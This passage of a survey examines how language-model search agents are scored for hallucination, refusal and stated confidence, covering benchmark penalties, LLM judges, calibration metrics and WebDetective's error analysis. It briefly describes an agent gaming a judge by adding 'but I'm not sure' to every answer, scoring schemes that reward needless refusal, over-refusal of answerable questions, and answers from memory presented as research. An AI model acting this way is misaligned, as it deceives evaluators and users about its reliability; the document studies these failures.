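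"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing how existing benchmarks are scored, because adding one more test for made-up facts would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the penalty *k*, calculated from the confidence threshold *t*. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, evidently a slip) and 9 at 90%. Some human exams have used similar rules, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

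Telling the model the target matters as much as having a penalty. If A, B and C are one agent at three levels of caution, A's behaviour is best for targets below 17%, B's for targets between 17% and 50%, and C's above that. Without knowing the target, an agent has to pick one level, which will be wrong for some users. If it is told the target, it can adjust its caution and could be the best at every target. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment "behavioral calibration". A tester can check it by varying the target and counting correct answers and errors, without asking the model for a probability.

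Other researchers have mostly accepted the argument about incentives but questioned how much it explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training itself may reward confidence. Developers often train a chat model against a reward model, a second model that scores its responses, and some reward models give long, confident responses higher scores than accurate ones. If training does reward confidence, better benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

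*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other explanations alongside this argument. One is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches models to please. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. That proof may rule out a model that answers everything correctly, but not one that avoids falsehoods by refusing. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors.

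The most serious gap is in the evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, that the model can't recall the fact and that it gains by not refusing, but don't separate them experimentally. The mathematics in step 2 is sound and the survey in step 3 is fair, but neither measures how much real guessing comes from the incentive not to refuse. A direct test would train the same model under different scoring rules and compare how often it guesses, as Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have done with small search agents.

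### Knowledge and guessing in current models

Leading models guess at different rates on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, so benchmark grading cannot fully explain how often they guess. The benchmark, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The models get no search tool or documents, so the results show only how they behave when answering from memory. This is still relevant to search agents, which may fall back on memory when a search fails, but an agent that has retrieved a page could behave quite differently.

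The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct. In effect, this is how often a model guesses when it can't get the answer. The rate would be 100% for agent A, 40% for B and 8% for C.

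In the first results, from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%. But Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so they answered about 39% and 49% of all questions wrongly, which gave them net scores of about 0 and −10. The best of the 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8, and Jackson and colleagues calculated that a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

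Scores have since risen greatly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become easy for most models, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two figures is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%. The remaining 9% are refusals or partly correct answers. Of the questions it doesn't get fully right, Fable 5.2 therefore answers about 57% wrongly (between 51% and 63%, given the rounding of the published scores).

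Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model that rarely guesses clearly doesn't always answer many questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon can't be right on more than about 66% of the questions, because it makes so few errors that a higher share would put its net score in the top three, and it isn't there.

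Which model is better again depends on the penalty for wrong answers. A hypothetical model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% would answer 1.6% of all questions wrongly. It would score 58 with a penalty of 1, below Fable 5.2's 67, but 55 with a penalty of 3, above Fable 5.2's 43.

Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate can reward a model for refusing a question it would have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's overall index, and gives 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong. If it refused one of the 79, it would still make 12 errors, but out of 22 responses that weren't correct instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would fall from 57% to 55%. The two parts' combined contribution to the index would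 rise slightly, from 10.04 to 10.07 points.

The test also doesn't tell models how heavily it penalizes wrong answers. Its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints, states only that admitting they don't know is better than getting the answer wrong. A model that is 60% sure might reasonably refuse, although the net score rewards answering when confidence is above 50%. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect how they interpret the prompt. Kalai and colleagues want to solve this problem by stating the penalty.

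### How judges treat hedged answers

All these scores require sorting the responses into correct, wrong and refused. In most recent studies, another language model does the sorting. It has little trouble with plain answers and plain refusals, but benchmarks have different rules for classifying a hedged answer such as "Perhaps 1997, but I'm not sure".

OverSearchQA uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with separate instructions for answerable and unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, hedging doesn't affect the grade. One example of a "correct" response in the instructions names Barack Obama's daughters and adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to check. On unanswerable questions, the judge checks whether the response is a refusal, and even an answer can count as a refusal if it expresses enough doubt. An agent could exploit this by adding "but I'm not sure" to every response.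 Its correct answers would get full marks, and its invented answers might count as refusals. The instructions are also inconsistent, because under a later passage, an agent that expresses doubt but keeps trying to answer has not refused.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues compared the judge's labels with a person's on 100 responses to unanswerable questions, and the two agreed on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response a refusal and the person didn't. The team considers this acceptable because it doesn't systematically favour any model. But all 100 responses came from GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison can't show whether the judge favours models that hedge more.

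HopRefusalBench is stricter. It counts a hedged response that still answers as a hallucination, and Xie, Sun and colleagues also require a refusal to give the right reason. One question asks which country will host the 2050 edition of the sports competition that Cuba first entered in 1900. An agent that says nobody knows who will host the 2050 Olympics gets credit. An agent that says it couldn't identify the competition does not, although OverSearchQA's judge would probably accept either reply. HopRefusalBench's judge agreed with a person on 75 of 86 responses. It was good at recognising proper refusals and hallucinations, and weakest at telling apart different kinds of faulty refusal.

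Other set-ups hide the hedge from the judge. Liu and colleagues have their agents put the final answer in a marked box, and the judge assesses only what is in the box. If the agent writes "1997" in the box and expresses its doubts in the text before it, the judge sees an unqualified answer.

Search exhaustion, where an agent uses up its searches and returns no response, raises a similar problem for any score with only three categories. On HopRefusalBench, Qwen3.6-27B ended 54.8% of its attempts this way and properly refused only 16.2% of the questions. Xie, Sun and colleagues count the two outcomes separately. If they had counted exhaustion as refusal, the proper refusal rate would have been 71%.

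Penalties for wrong answers magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge marks a correct answer as wrong, the agent loses 1 point under plain accuracy but 1 + *k* points with a penalty of *k*, because it misses the point it earned and is also penalized for an error it didn't make. At a penalty of 9, two such mistakes in 100 questions would lower an agent's score by 20 points. A judge that is good enough for measuring accuracy may therefore be too unreliable for scoring with high penalties, where refusals matter most.

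## Stated confidence and whether it can be trusted

The argument for giving a best guess instead of refusing assumes that the agent can attach an honest probability to the guess. Researchers usually get that probability by asking for it: the prompt tells the agent to write a number from 0 to 100 next to its answer. Whether users can take the number at face value depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a calibrated agent gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence, about seventy are correct. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the condition as

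Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The equation has to hold for every value of *p* that the agent uses.

Calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, differs from ranking, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent that gets 40% of questions right and states 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. An agent that states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one ranks perfectly, but its confidence is much too high if it is often wrong.

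Neither property determines whether the agent will refuse to answer. An agent can state 10% confidence in an answer and still give it, and some of the prompts in this research require it to answer.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose an agent answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets three right, then states 60% confidence on the other five and gets one right.

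To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Stated confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 points in the first bin (90% against 60%) and by 40 points in the second (60% against 20%). Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.35.

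The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*cᵢ* − *Yᵢ*)²

A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. A right answer at 60% adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The sum for the ten answers is 3.25, which gives a score of 0.325.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Four right and six wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in 2, and the same in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Random confidence values would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

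The table compares this agent with two others that give the same ten answers but state different confidence levels. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.71 |
| 60% or 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 40% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The second row shows the result of recalibration, in which a developer looks up the agent's record and replaces "90%" with 60% and "60%" with 20%. This removes the calibration error without changing how the answers are ranked. The third row also has no calibration error, but it is useless for telling answers apart. The Brier score differs between the last two rows because it depends on both calibration and ranking.

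The value of ECE changes with the number of bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method looks best. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ECE also doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. In that paper, models were underconfident on one set of answers, stating 80.5% confidence on average but being right 92.0% of the time.

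### Confidence along a chain

An answer that depends on several hops usually deserves less confidence than any one of them. The chances of getting independent hops right multiply, so an agent with a 90% chance on each of four hops gets all four right only about 66% of the time. If it reports 90% confidence in the final answer because it is 90% sure of each fact, it is overconfident by about 24 points.

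Hops are often not independent. If an agent gets each of four hops right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all four right can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The chance is 60% if it never gets more than one hop wrong on the same question, and 90% if it gets every hop wrong on the same tenth of questions. Multiplying the hops' success rates gives the exact answer if each rate is the chance that a hop is right *given that the earlier hops were right*, but an agent can't easily know those chances because it may not notice an earlier mistake.

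Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing all of them without a mistake, but the model did so 62% of the time. Multiplication underestimated the rate because successes tended to occur together. It also underestimates the reliability of search agents that notice a wrong hop and go back, or reach the right answer by a shortcut.

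Overconfidence at each hop grows over a chain of hops. An agent that states 95% confidence at each hop but is right 80% of the time is overconfident by 15 points on one hop. Over four hops, its multiplied confidence is 81% but its chance of getting every hop right is 41%, a gap of 40 points. Lin and colleagues saw this when a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, but 0.36 to 0.53 when they multiplied the four confidences to predict whether all four answers were right.

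Many methods use only the confidence of the last step, which avoids multiplying confidences across steps, according to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026). This is risky for multi-hop questions. In the *Winds of the Pampas* example, an agent could reasonably be 99% sure of the last step, Pappier's birthplace, even though nothing connected him with the film. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores a trajectory by its last, average and lowest step confidence. If the agent had given the link between Pappier and the film 20% confidence, the last-step score would be 99%, the average about 60% and the lowest 20%. Only the lowest score would have shown the user that there was a problem, and it would have done so only if the agent had reported low confidence in that link.

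### BrowseComp and harder tests

Much of the evidence on search agents' confidence comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of human-written questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Under its standard prompt, agents state their confidence in each answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early results from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, in which agents with search tools had higher calibration errors than models without them. Browsing could therefore help an agent find more answers while making its stated confidence less trustworthy.

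Since then, accuracy has risen from 30% to over 90% in barely ten months, according to *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents.

OpenAI's table reports accuracy but not calibration error, which would be of little use at scores this high. An agent that is right 91.5% of the time and states 100% confidence on every question has an expected calibration error of only 0.085. It would look well calibrated on BrowseComp, but its stated confidence wouldn't help identify the 8.5% of answers that are wrong.

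Models get most LoHoSearch questions wrong, so high average confidence on them would be overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues built the 544 questions from a graph of 7.6 million linked Wikipedia pages. They chose obscure pages as answers and wrote clues that each fit many candidates, so that only the combination identifies the answer. They then dropped questions that a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent answered correctly across several attempts. The best of eleven models from the first half of 2026, GPT-5.5, got 34.7% right.

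Calibration errors on this test ranged from 31% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 76% for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, with GPT-5.5 at 48%. The high errors suggest that the models were overconfident, although Zhao and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the models were very uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right on 13% of questions and had an error of 72%. A model that is so rarely right can't understate its chances by much, so nearly all of its error must come from overstating its confidence. The exact figures are less certain than this pattern, because some models didn't state their confidence on some questions.

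The same test also shows that badly calibrated confidence scores can be useful. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose calibration error was 48%, attempt each question 16 times. A single attempt was right about 9% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right on 38.3% of questions. The answer with the highest stated confidence was right on 24.6% of questions, more often than the most common answer.

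### Using confidence to decide whether to try again

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap between calibration and ranking by comparing stated confidence with accuracy, in five-point bins, for two open models on BrowseComp, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. Read as probabilities, the confidence scores were badly wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1, the better of the two models, was right 53.33% of the time when it stated 90% to 94% confidence.

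Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy. Accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and when confidence was above 95% it was more than double the overall average, which was 30.49% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Asking for a confidence score did not lower accuracy, since DeepSeek had reported 30.0% for the same model without one.

The prompt may have helped, because it told the models to assume that every question has an answer and never to say that they couldn't find one. A model whose search had failed therefore had to guess, and could signal the failure only by stating low confidence. Some of those answers at 20% or 30% confidence would probably have been refusals under another prompt.

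BrowseConf turns the ranking into a rule for spending effort:

1. The agent attempts the question and states its confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the agent returns the answer.
3. Otherwise it tries again, up to ten times.
4. If no attempt reaches the threshold, it returns the answer with the highest confidence.

Ou and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of questions, picking the lowest confidence above which accuracy beat the overall average by a chosen percentage. The rule requires only that accuracy rise with stated confidence, so a stated "90%" need not mean a 90% chance of being correct.

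In the three retry methods tested, the agent started from scratch, started with a summary of the previous attempt, or saw its earlier answers with an instruction to give a different one. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 33.8% (1) | 29.5% (1) |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) |
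| The same, weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 38.7% (10) |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% (3.76) | 41.3% (5.67) |
| Retry with a summary | 48.7% (3.31) | 40.1% (5.55) |
| Retry with a different answer | 54.5% (3.87) | 41.8% (5.72) |

For gpt-oss-120b, retrying from scratch did as well as the weighted vote, using fewer than four attempts per question instead of ten. It still missed many right answers that the model could find. In ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once on 70.3% of questions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 68.6%.

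Requiring the agent to give a different answer can make it abandon a correct one. On BrowseComp-ZH, this method raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 51.1% on the first attempt to 54.3%, while retrying from scratch raised it to 59.2%. Setting the confidence threshold too high causes a similar problem, because the agent then redoes answers that were already correct.

When none of its ten attempts reaches the confidence threshold, BrowseConf returns its best guess. Refusing at that point would probably have prevented many errors and lost few correct answers, because low-confidence answers were rarely right. Ou and colleagues didn't test this, and their prompt ruled out refusals.

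### Does searching make agents overconfident?

A search agent could be overconfident simply because its underlying model is. Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study to test whether tools add to the problem. They compared three set-ups of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: no tool, a tool with instructions for using it, and the same tool after the model had been trained with reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and, for mathematics, a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes and returns the output.

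They then averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. Ideally, this average would be close to zero.

| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool with instructions | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
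| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, and using code lowered it. Reinforcement learning strengthened both effects, so its effect on confidence depends on the tool.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes with an error message, which is evidence that something is wrong. A search engine almost always returns something, and the text tends to share words with the question, so the model can mistake it for support. They also suggest that the model treats its answer as well researched simply because it has searched. But the pilot study didn't test the explanation. It also never gave the model code for factual questions or search for mathematics, so part of the difference could come from the subject.

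The measure is also limited because it covers only wrong answers. If search raised confidence just as much on right answers, the table would look the same, and the model's confidence might still rank right answers above wrong ones as well as before. Xuan and colleagues used one fixed set of questions, which made the three set-ups comparable, but the questions were the hardest ones for this model. The model is also very small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters, and Xuan and colleagues say they don't know how the effect changes with size.

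Their later tests fill part of the gap, because they scored right and wrong answers together. After ordinary search training, the 3B model was right on 27.4% of HotpotQA questions, with an ECE of 0.699 and an AUROC of 0.599. A 7B model that they trained in the same way was right on 54.8%, with an ECE of 0.424 and an AUROC of 0.551. If the errors were all overconfidence, both models stated about 97% on average, although one was right twice as often as the other. With AUROCs that close to 0.5, their confidence also said little about which answers were right. (The same paper goes on to reward honest confidence during training.)

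ECE also depends heavily on what the agent can search. With the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the 3B agent was right on 34.8% of the questions in SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions, and its ECE was 0.610. With live web search, it was right on 76.2%, so its ECE would have been only 0.24 even if it had stated 100% confidence every time. A better search engine can therefore make an agent look much better calibrated even if the agent is no better at telling which of its answers are right.

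### Confidence before the answer

A confidence estimate given only with the final answer comes too late to avoid unnecessary searches. An agent that could tell midway that its search was failing could change course or refuse early. Lin and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 300 HotpotQA questions, allowing up to six steps per question. At every step, they asked the model for the probability that its final answer would be right.

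At the first step, the model's stated probability of success was on average 16.6 points too low, and at the sixth it was 32.0 points too high. Averaged over all steps, ECE was a moderate 0.125, which hides both errors. The stated probability hardly changed, since it works out to about 49% at the first step and 45% at the sixth, but the mix of questions did. The model was eventually right on 65.7% of all questions, but on only 13.3% of the 15 that reached the sixth step. Easy questions finish early, so the remaining ones are mostly those the model will get wrong, and its stated confidence didn't reflect this.

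Lin and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence with a single adjustment for all steps. This lowered overall ECE to 0.028, but overconfidence at late steps stayed almost as large as before. To reduce that overconfidence, a correction would also have to take the step into account.

In the same test, a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got more questions right (71.7%) but was overconfident throughout, by 24.5 points in the early steps and 60.8 points in the late ones. The late figure comes from only 13 observations. Its overall ECE was 0.248, about twice that of the weaker model.

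Lin and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence predicts success better than a count of the steps so far. On HotpotQA, confidence ranked Gemini's attempts clearly better than the count did. For the Qwen model, the difference was too small to be sure of. In ALFWorld's household tasks, where attempts could run to 50 steps, the count was much better. The stated confidence of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had an AUROC of 0.293 there, so it was typically *higher* for attempts that failed. A developer who plans to use confidence to decide when to stop a search should first check that it predicts success better than the step count.

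It is less clear why agents stay confident late in a run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found agents overconfident throughout, suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has committed to instead of criticizing it. The paper recommends using confidence scores for ranking and recalibrating them before treating them as probabilities.

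Developers can also estimate confidence separately instead of relying on the agent's own estimate. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) sorts the usual methods into those that use the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, those that repeat the task and compare the results, and those that ask the model to assess itself. For search agents, repeating the task is expensive, and commercial models often don't provide word probabilities. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* instead estimates confidence from the whole trajectory. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) does this without training data by breaking one finished trajectory into a graph, estimating confidence for each piece and combining the estimates. Each overall estimate costs $0.04 to $0.07.

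A confidence estimator fitted to an agent's past trajectories may not suit the agent after reinforcement learning, which changes how it searches and reasons. How well such estimators carry over is an open question, according to *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026).

### Confidence in research reports

A long research report has no single answer to which an agent can attach a confidence score. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) divide a report into sections and each section into search queries. For each query, a model thinks, searches and reads in turn, giving a confidence score as it goes. A small added component, trained together with the model, computes the score from the model's internal state.

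The paper includes one trace, on the investment principles of the Chinese investor Duan Yongping. After the first search, the model's confidence score was 3, apparently out of 10. One of the results already named his three principles: don't short, don't borrow money, and don't touch what you don't understand. The model opened that page and its score rose to 8, though the page returned only the sentence already shown in the search results. The score fell to 5 after a second search and rose to 6 after the model read another fragment of a page. The largest increase therefore followed a step that added no evidence, even though the changes in score look like careful weighing of evidence.

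Yuan and colleagues tested calibration on xBench-DeepSearch, a set of hard search questions. Their model had a normalized ECE of 0.34, slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.36 and GPT-4o at 0.39. But they say the model's confidence score reflects how well the evidence supports its current conclusion, whereas ECE tests the score as a probability that the final answer is right. They also measured calibration on questions with known answers, so we don't know how well calibrated the scores are for claims in reports. Even if the scores for single claims were perfectly calibrated, a report with ten independent claims at 90% each would have only a 35% chance of being entirely correct.

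## Wrong answers to questions that have an answer

High stated confidence in a wrong answer doesn't show where the agent went wrong. When the question has an answer, the error usually has one of three sources:

- Missing evidence: the agent reads Kane Cornes's page, gives up on the family and names a plausible footballer.
- Unused evidence: the agent opens the pages on Kane, Chad and Nicole, and still names the wrong man.
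- Memory offered as research: the agent had a name in mind from the start, found nothing to confirm it, and gives it as the result of its search.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent lacked evidence, reasoned badly from it, or answered from memory. An agent without evidence should search more or refuse. If it has the evidence, it needs to reason better, and refusing would be over-refusal. An answer from memory may well be right, but the user should know that no page supports it.

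### How WebDetective separates them

WebDetective, the source of the Cornes question, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. All 200 of its questions work like that one, with the direct link removed and each later page hidden until the agent reaches the one before. *Demystifying Deep Search* describes how its builders chose them:

1. They found the shortest remaining route between the question's page and the answer's, and kept the sentence behind each link as a piece of evidence.
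2. They had a language model, Qwen3-235B, try the question with no evidence, with all of it, and with each piece missing in turn. A question survived only if the model needed every piece.
3. Two researchers checked that the reasoning held and that the wording gave no hints. They kept 200 of about 450 questions.

Because the builders know the chain, they can test whether an agent had what it needed to answer, which they call knowledge sufficiency. They check which facts in the chain appear on pages the agent visited, then probe the model's memory for the rest. The agent's knowledge is sufficient if no fact is missing, or if a judge model can answer from the visited pages alone. The second test covers agents that took a different route. For example, one question is which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended route goes through a single by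 the band Belle and Sebastian, but an agent can also find the answer in the band's discography.

Three scores then combine sufficiency with what the agent did. The first two are F1 scores, which balance how many of the right cases the agent caught against how many false alarms it raised:

Good Refusal F1 = 2 × refusals with knowledge missing / (all refusals + all questions with knowledge missing)

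Knowledge Utilisation F1 = 2 × right answers with sufficient knowledge / (all answers + all questions with sufficient knowledge)

Generation Score = average of the two F1 scores × share of questions with sufficient knowledge

The last factor keeps an agent from earning a high Generation Score by searching little and refusing nearly everything. Grok-4's two F1 scores, 37.63% and 56.19%, average 46.91%. The model had sufficient knowledge on 74% of questions, so its Generation Score is 46.91% × 0.74 = 34.71%, the highest of the 25 models.

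The table gives results for four of those models, all from 2025 and since overtaken by stronger ones.

| Model | Correct | Sufficient knowledge | Good Refusal F1 | Knowledge Utilisation F1 | Generation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 71.0% | 9.37% | 49.40% | 20.86% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.89% | 49.58% | 23.21% |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 74.0% | 37.63% | 56.19% | 34.71% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 13.5% | 54.5% | 53.95% | 19.46% | 20.00% |

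### Counting the errors

There are only 200 questions, so the published percentages are precise enough to convert back to whole numbers of answers and refusals. These counts are easier to interpret than the F1 scores.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: refused | Missing: right | Missing: wrong | Missing: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 83 | 56 | 3 | 29 | 26 | 3 |
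| GPT-5 | 88 | 69 | 1 | 13 | 27 | 2 |
| Grok-4 | 84 | 34 | 30 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 18 | 25 | 66 | 9 | 24 | 58 |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 each got 101 questions right, but GPT-5 got 96 wrong and Grok-4 got 50 wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each error, Grok-4 would score 0.26 and GPT-5 would score 0.03.

Most of the wrong answers came when the agent had sufficient knowledge, including 69 of GPT-5's 96 and 68% of those from o3-Pro and Grok-4. More searching would not have supplied a missing fact in these cases. However, some of the facts were only in the model's memory, and a model may not recall a fact while working on the whole question even if it can produce that fact when asked directly.

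The sufficiency test also seems to miss some of what agents know. o3-Pro correctly answered 29 of the 58 questions where the test judged its knowledge incomplete, nearly as high a share as on the other questions. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but half is a lot for open-ended questions. Good Refusal F1 counts all 29 correct answers as failures to refuse.

### Does skill at combining facts lead to overconfidence?

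*Demystifying Deep Search* concludes that in current models "strong synthesis capability invariably leads to overconfidence". Synthesis here means combining facts into an answer. Its evidence is that o3, o3-Pro and GPT-5 use their knowledge well but have Good Refusal F1 scores below 10%.

The paper's results don't show that strong synthesis "invariably" comes with poor refusal. Grok-4 has the best Knowledge Utilisation F1 of all 25 models and the fourth-best Good Refusal F1. The correlation between the two scores across all the models is about −0.07, which is practically none. Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model built for search, combines weak synthesis (15.69%) with a Good Refusal F1 of zero. Of the six models with the best synthesis scores, the three from OpenAI have very low refusal scores, while the three from Anthropic and xAI have refusal scores between 29% and 38%. Differences in how the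 developers train their models could explain that split just as well as synthesis does.

Grok-4 is only a partial counterexample, because it still answered 33 of the 52 questions on which its knowledge was incomplete. It also refused 30 questions despite having sufficient knowledge, so some of its caution was over-refusal. It leads in Knowledge Utilisation F1 because it attempted fewer questions, and the formula counts every attempt against the agent. The lead doesn't show better synthesis, since Grok-4 was right 57% of the time when it had sufficient knowledge, compared with 56% for GPT-5.

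*Demystifying Deep Search* also treats Good Refusal F1 as a refusal rate. It describes Doubao-1.6-Flash and similar models as refusing appropriately in 40–54% of cases and calls them "self-aware" of their weakness. Doubao-1.6-Flash actually refused 62% of all questions, and its refusal rate was nearly the same whether some of the knowledge it needed was missing (64%) or none was (61%). If it had refused the same number of questions at random, its expected F1 would have been about 52%, compared with the 54% it got.

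The score also depends on how often knowledge is missing. An agent that refused all 200 questions would score 62.5%, higher than any model in the table, if it had Doubao-1.6-Flash's gaps in knowledge, but only 35% if it had GPT-5's. A fairer check is to compare a model's refusal rates with and without sufficient knowledge. Grok-4 refused 37% of the time when knowledge was missing and 20% when it wasn't, so its refusals are some evidence of missing knowledge.

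### Evidence found but not used

Two further tests in WebDetective examine why agents fail even when they have sufficient knowledge. Both give the model only the question and the relevant evidence it had found. If it still fails, WebDetective records "Forget", because the model can't fill the gaps in the evidence with facts it stated correctly when probed. If it succeeds, WebDetective records "Lead-astray", because the clutter of the original search must have interfered.

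Averaged over all models, Forget was about 10 points more common than Lead-astray, and *Demystifying Deep Search* concludes that forgetting is the main problem. For the stronger models, it was the other way round. GPT-5 had a Forget rate of 17.72% and a Lead-astray rate of 32.91%, and o3-Pro and Grok-4 also had more Lead-astray cases. Strong agents may therefore gain more from a tidier record of their search than from better recall. (By the paper's formal definition, the two rates are shares of the failures and should add up to 100%. GPT-5's add up to about 51%, and they fit shares of all the questions on which it had sufficient knowledge.)

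In the trajectories, clutter made agents lose track of people they had already found and search for them again. Some read the pages on Kane and Chad, thought about the family, and then went back to Kane's page as though starting over. Each repeat used up part of the budget and added to the clutter.

Results on other tests support the same conclusion. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how often four models used a document that supported the right answer after a search returned it. It counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. These figures probably understate use, because an agent can use a document later or without mentioning it. Pham and colleagues (2026), in *SealQA*, also found that models struggle to pick out relevant documents among many distractors.

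In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents use evidence, separately from how well they find it, by having one agent answer from another's searches. Search-R1, an agent trained with reinforcement learning, answered from evidence collected by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not been trained this way. Search-R1's answers overlapped more with the reference answers than Qwen's own did, by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, so Qwen had found some evidence that it failed to use.

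### EvidenceLoop

If agents have evidence and misuse it, one remedy is to make them show their evidence before they answer. *Demystifying Deep Search* tests this with EvidenceLoop, a workflow built around an existing model:

1. Three copies of the agent search in parallel.
2. One model extracts the main findings, and another merges them into notes for the next round. There are up to three rounds.
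3. A store keeps every retrieved page under an ID number, so that an agent can work from short notes and still fetch the original.
4. An agent that wants to answer has to split its answer into separate claims and attach a page to each.
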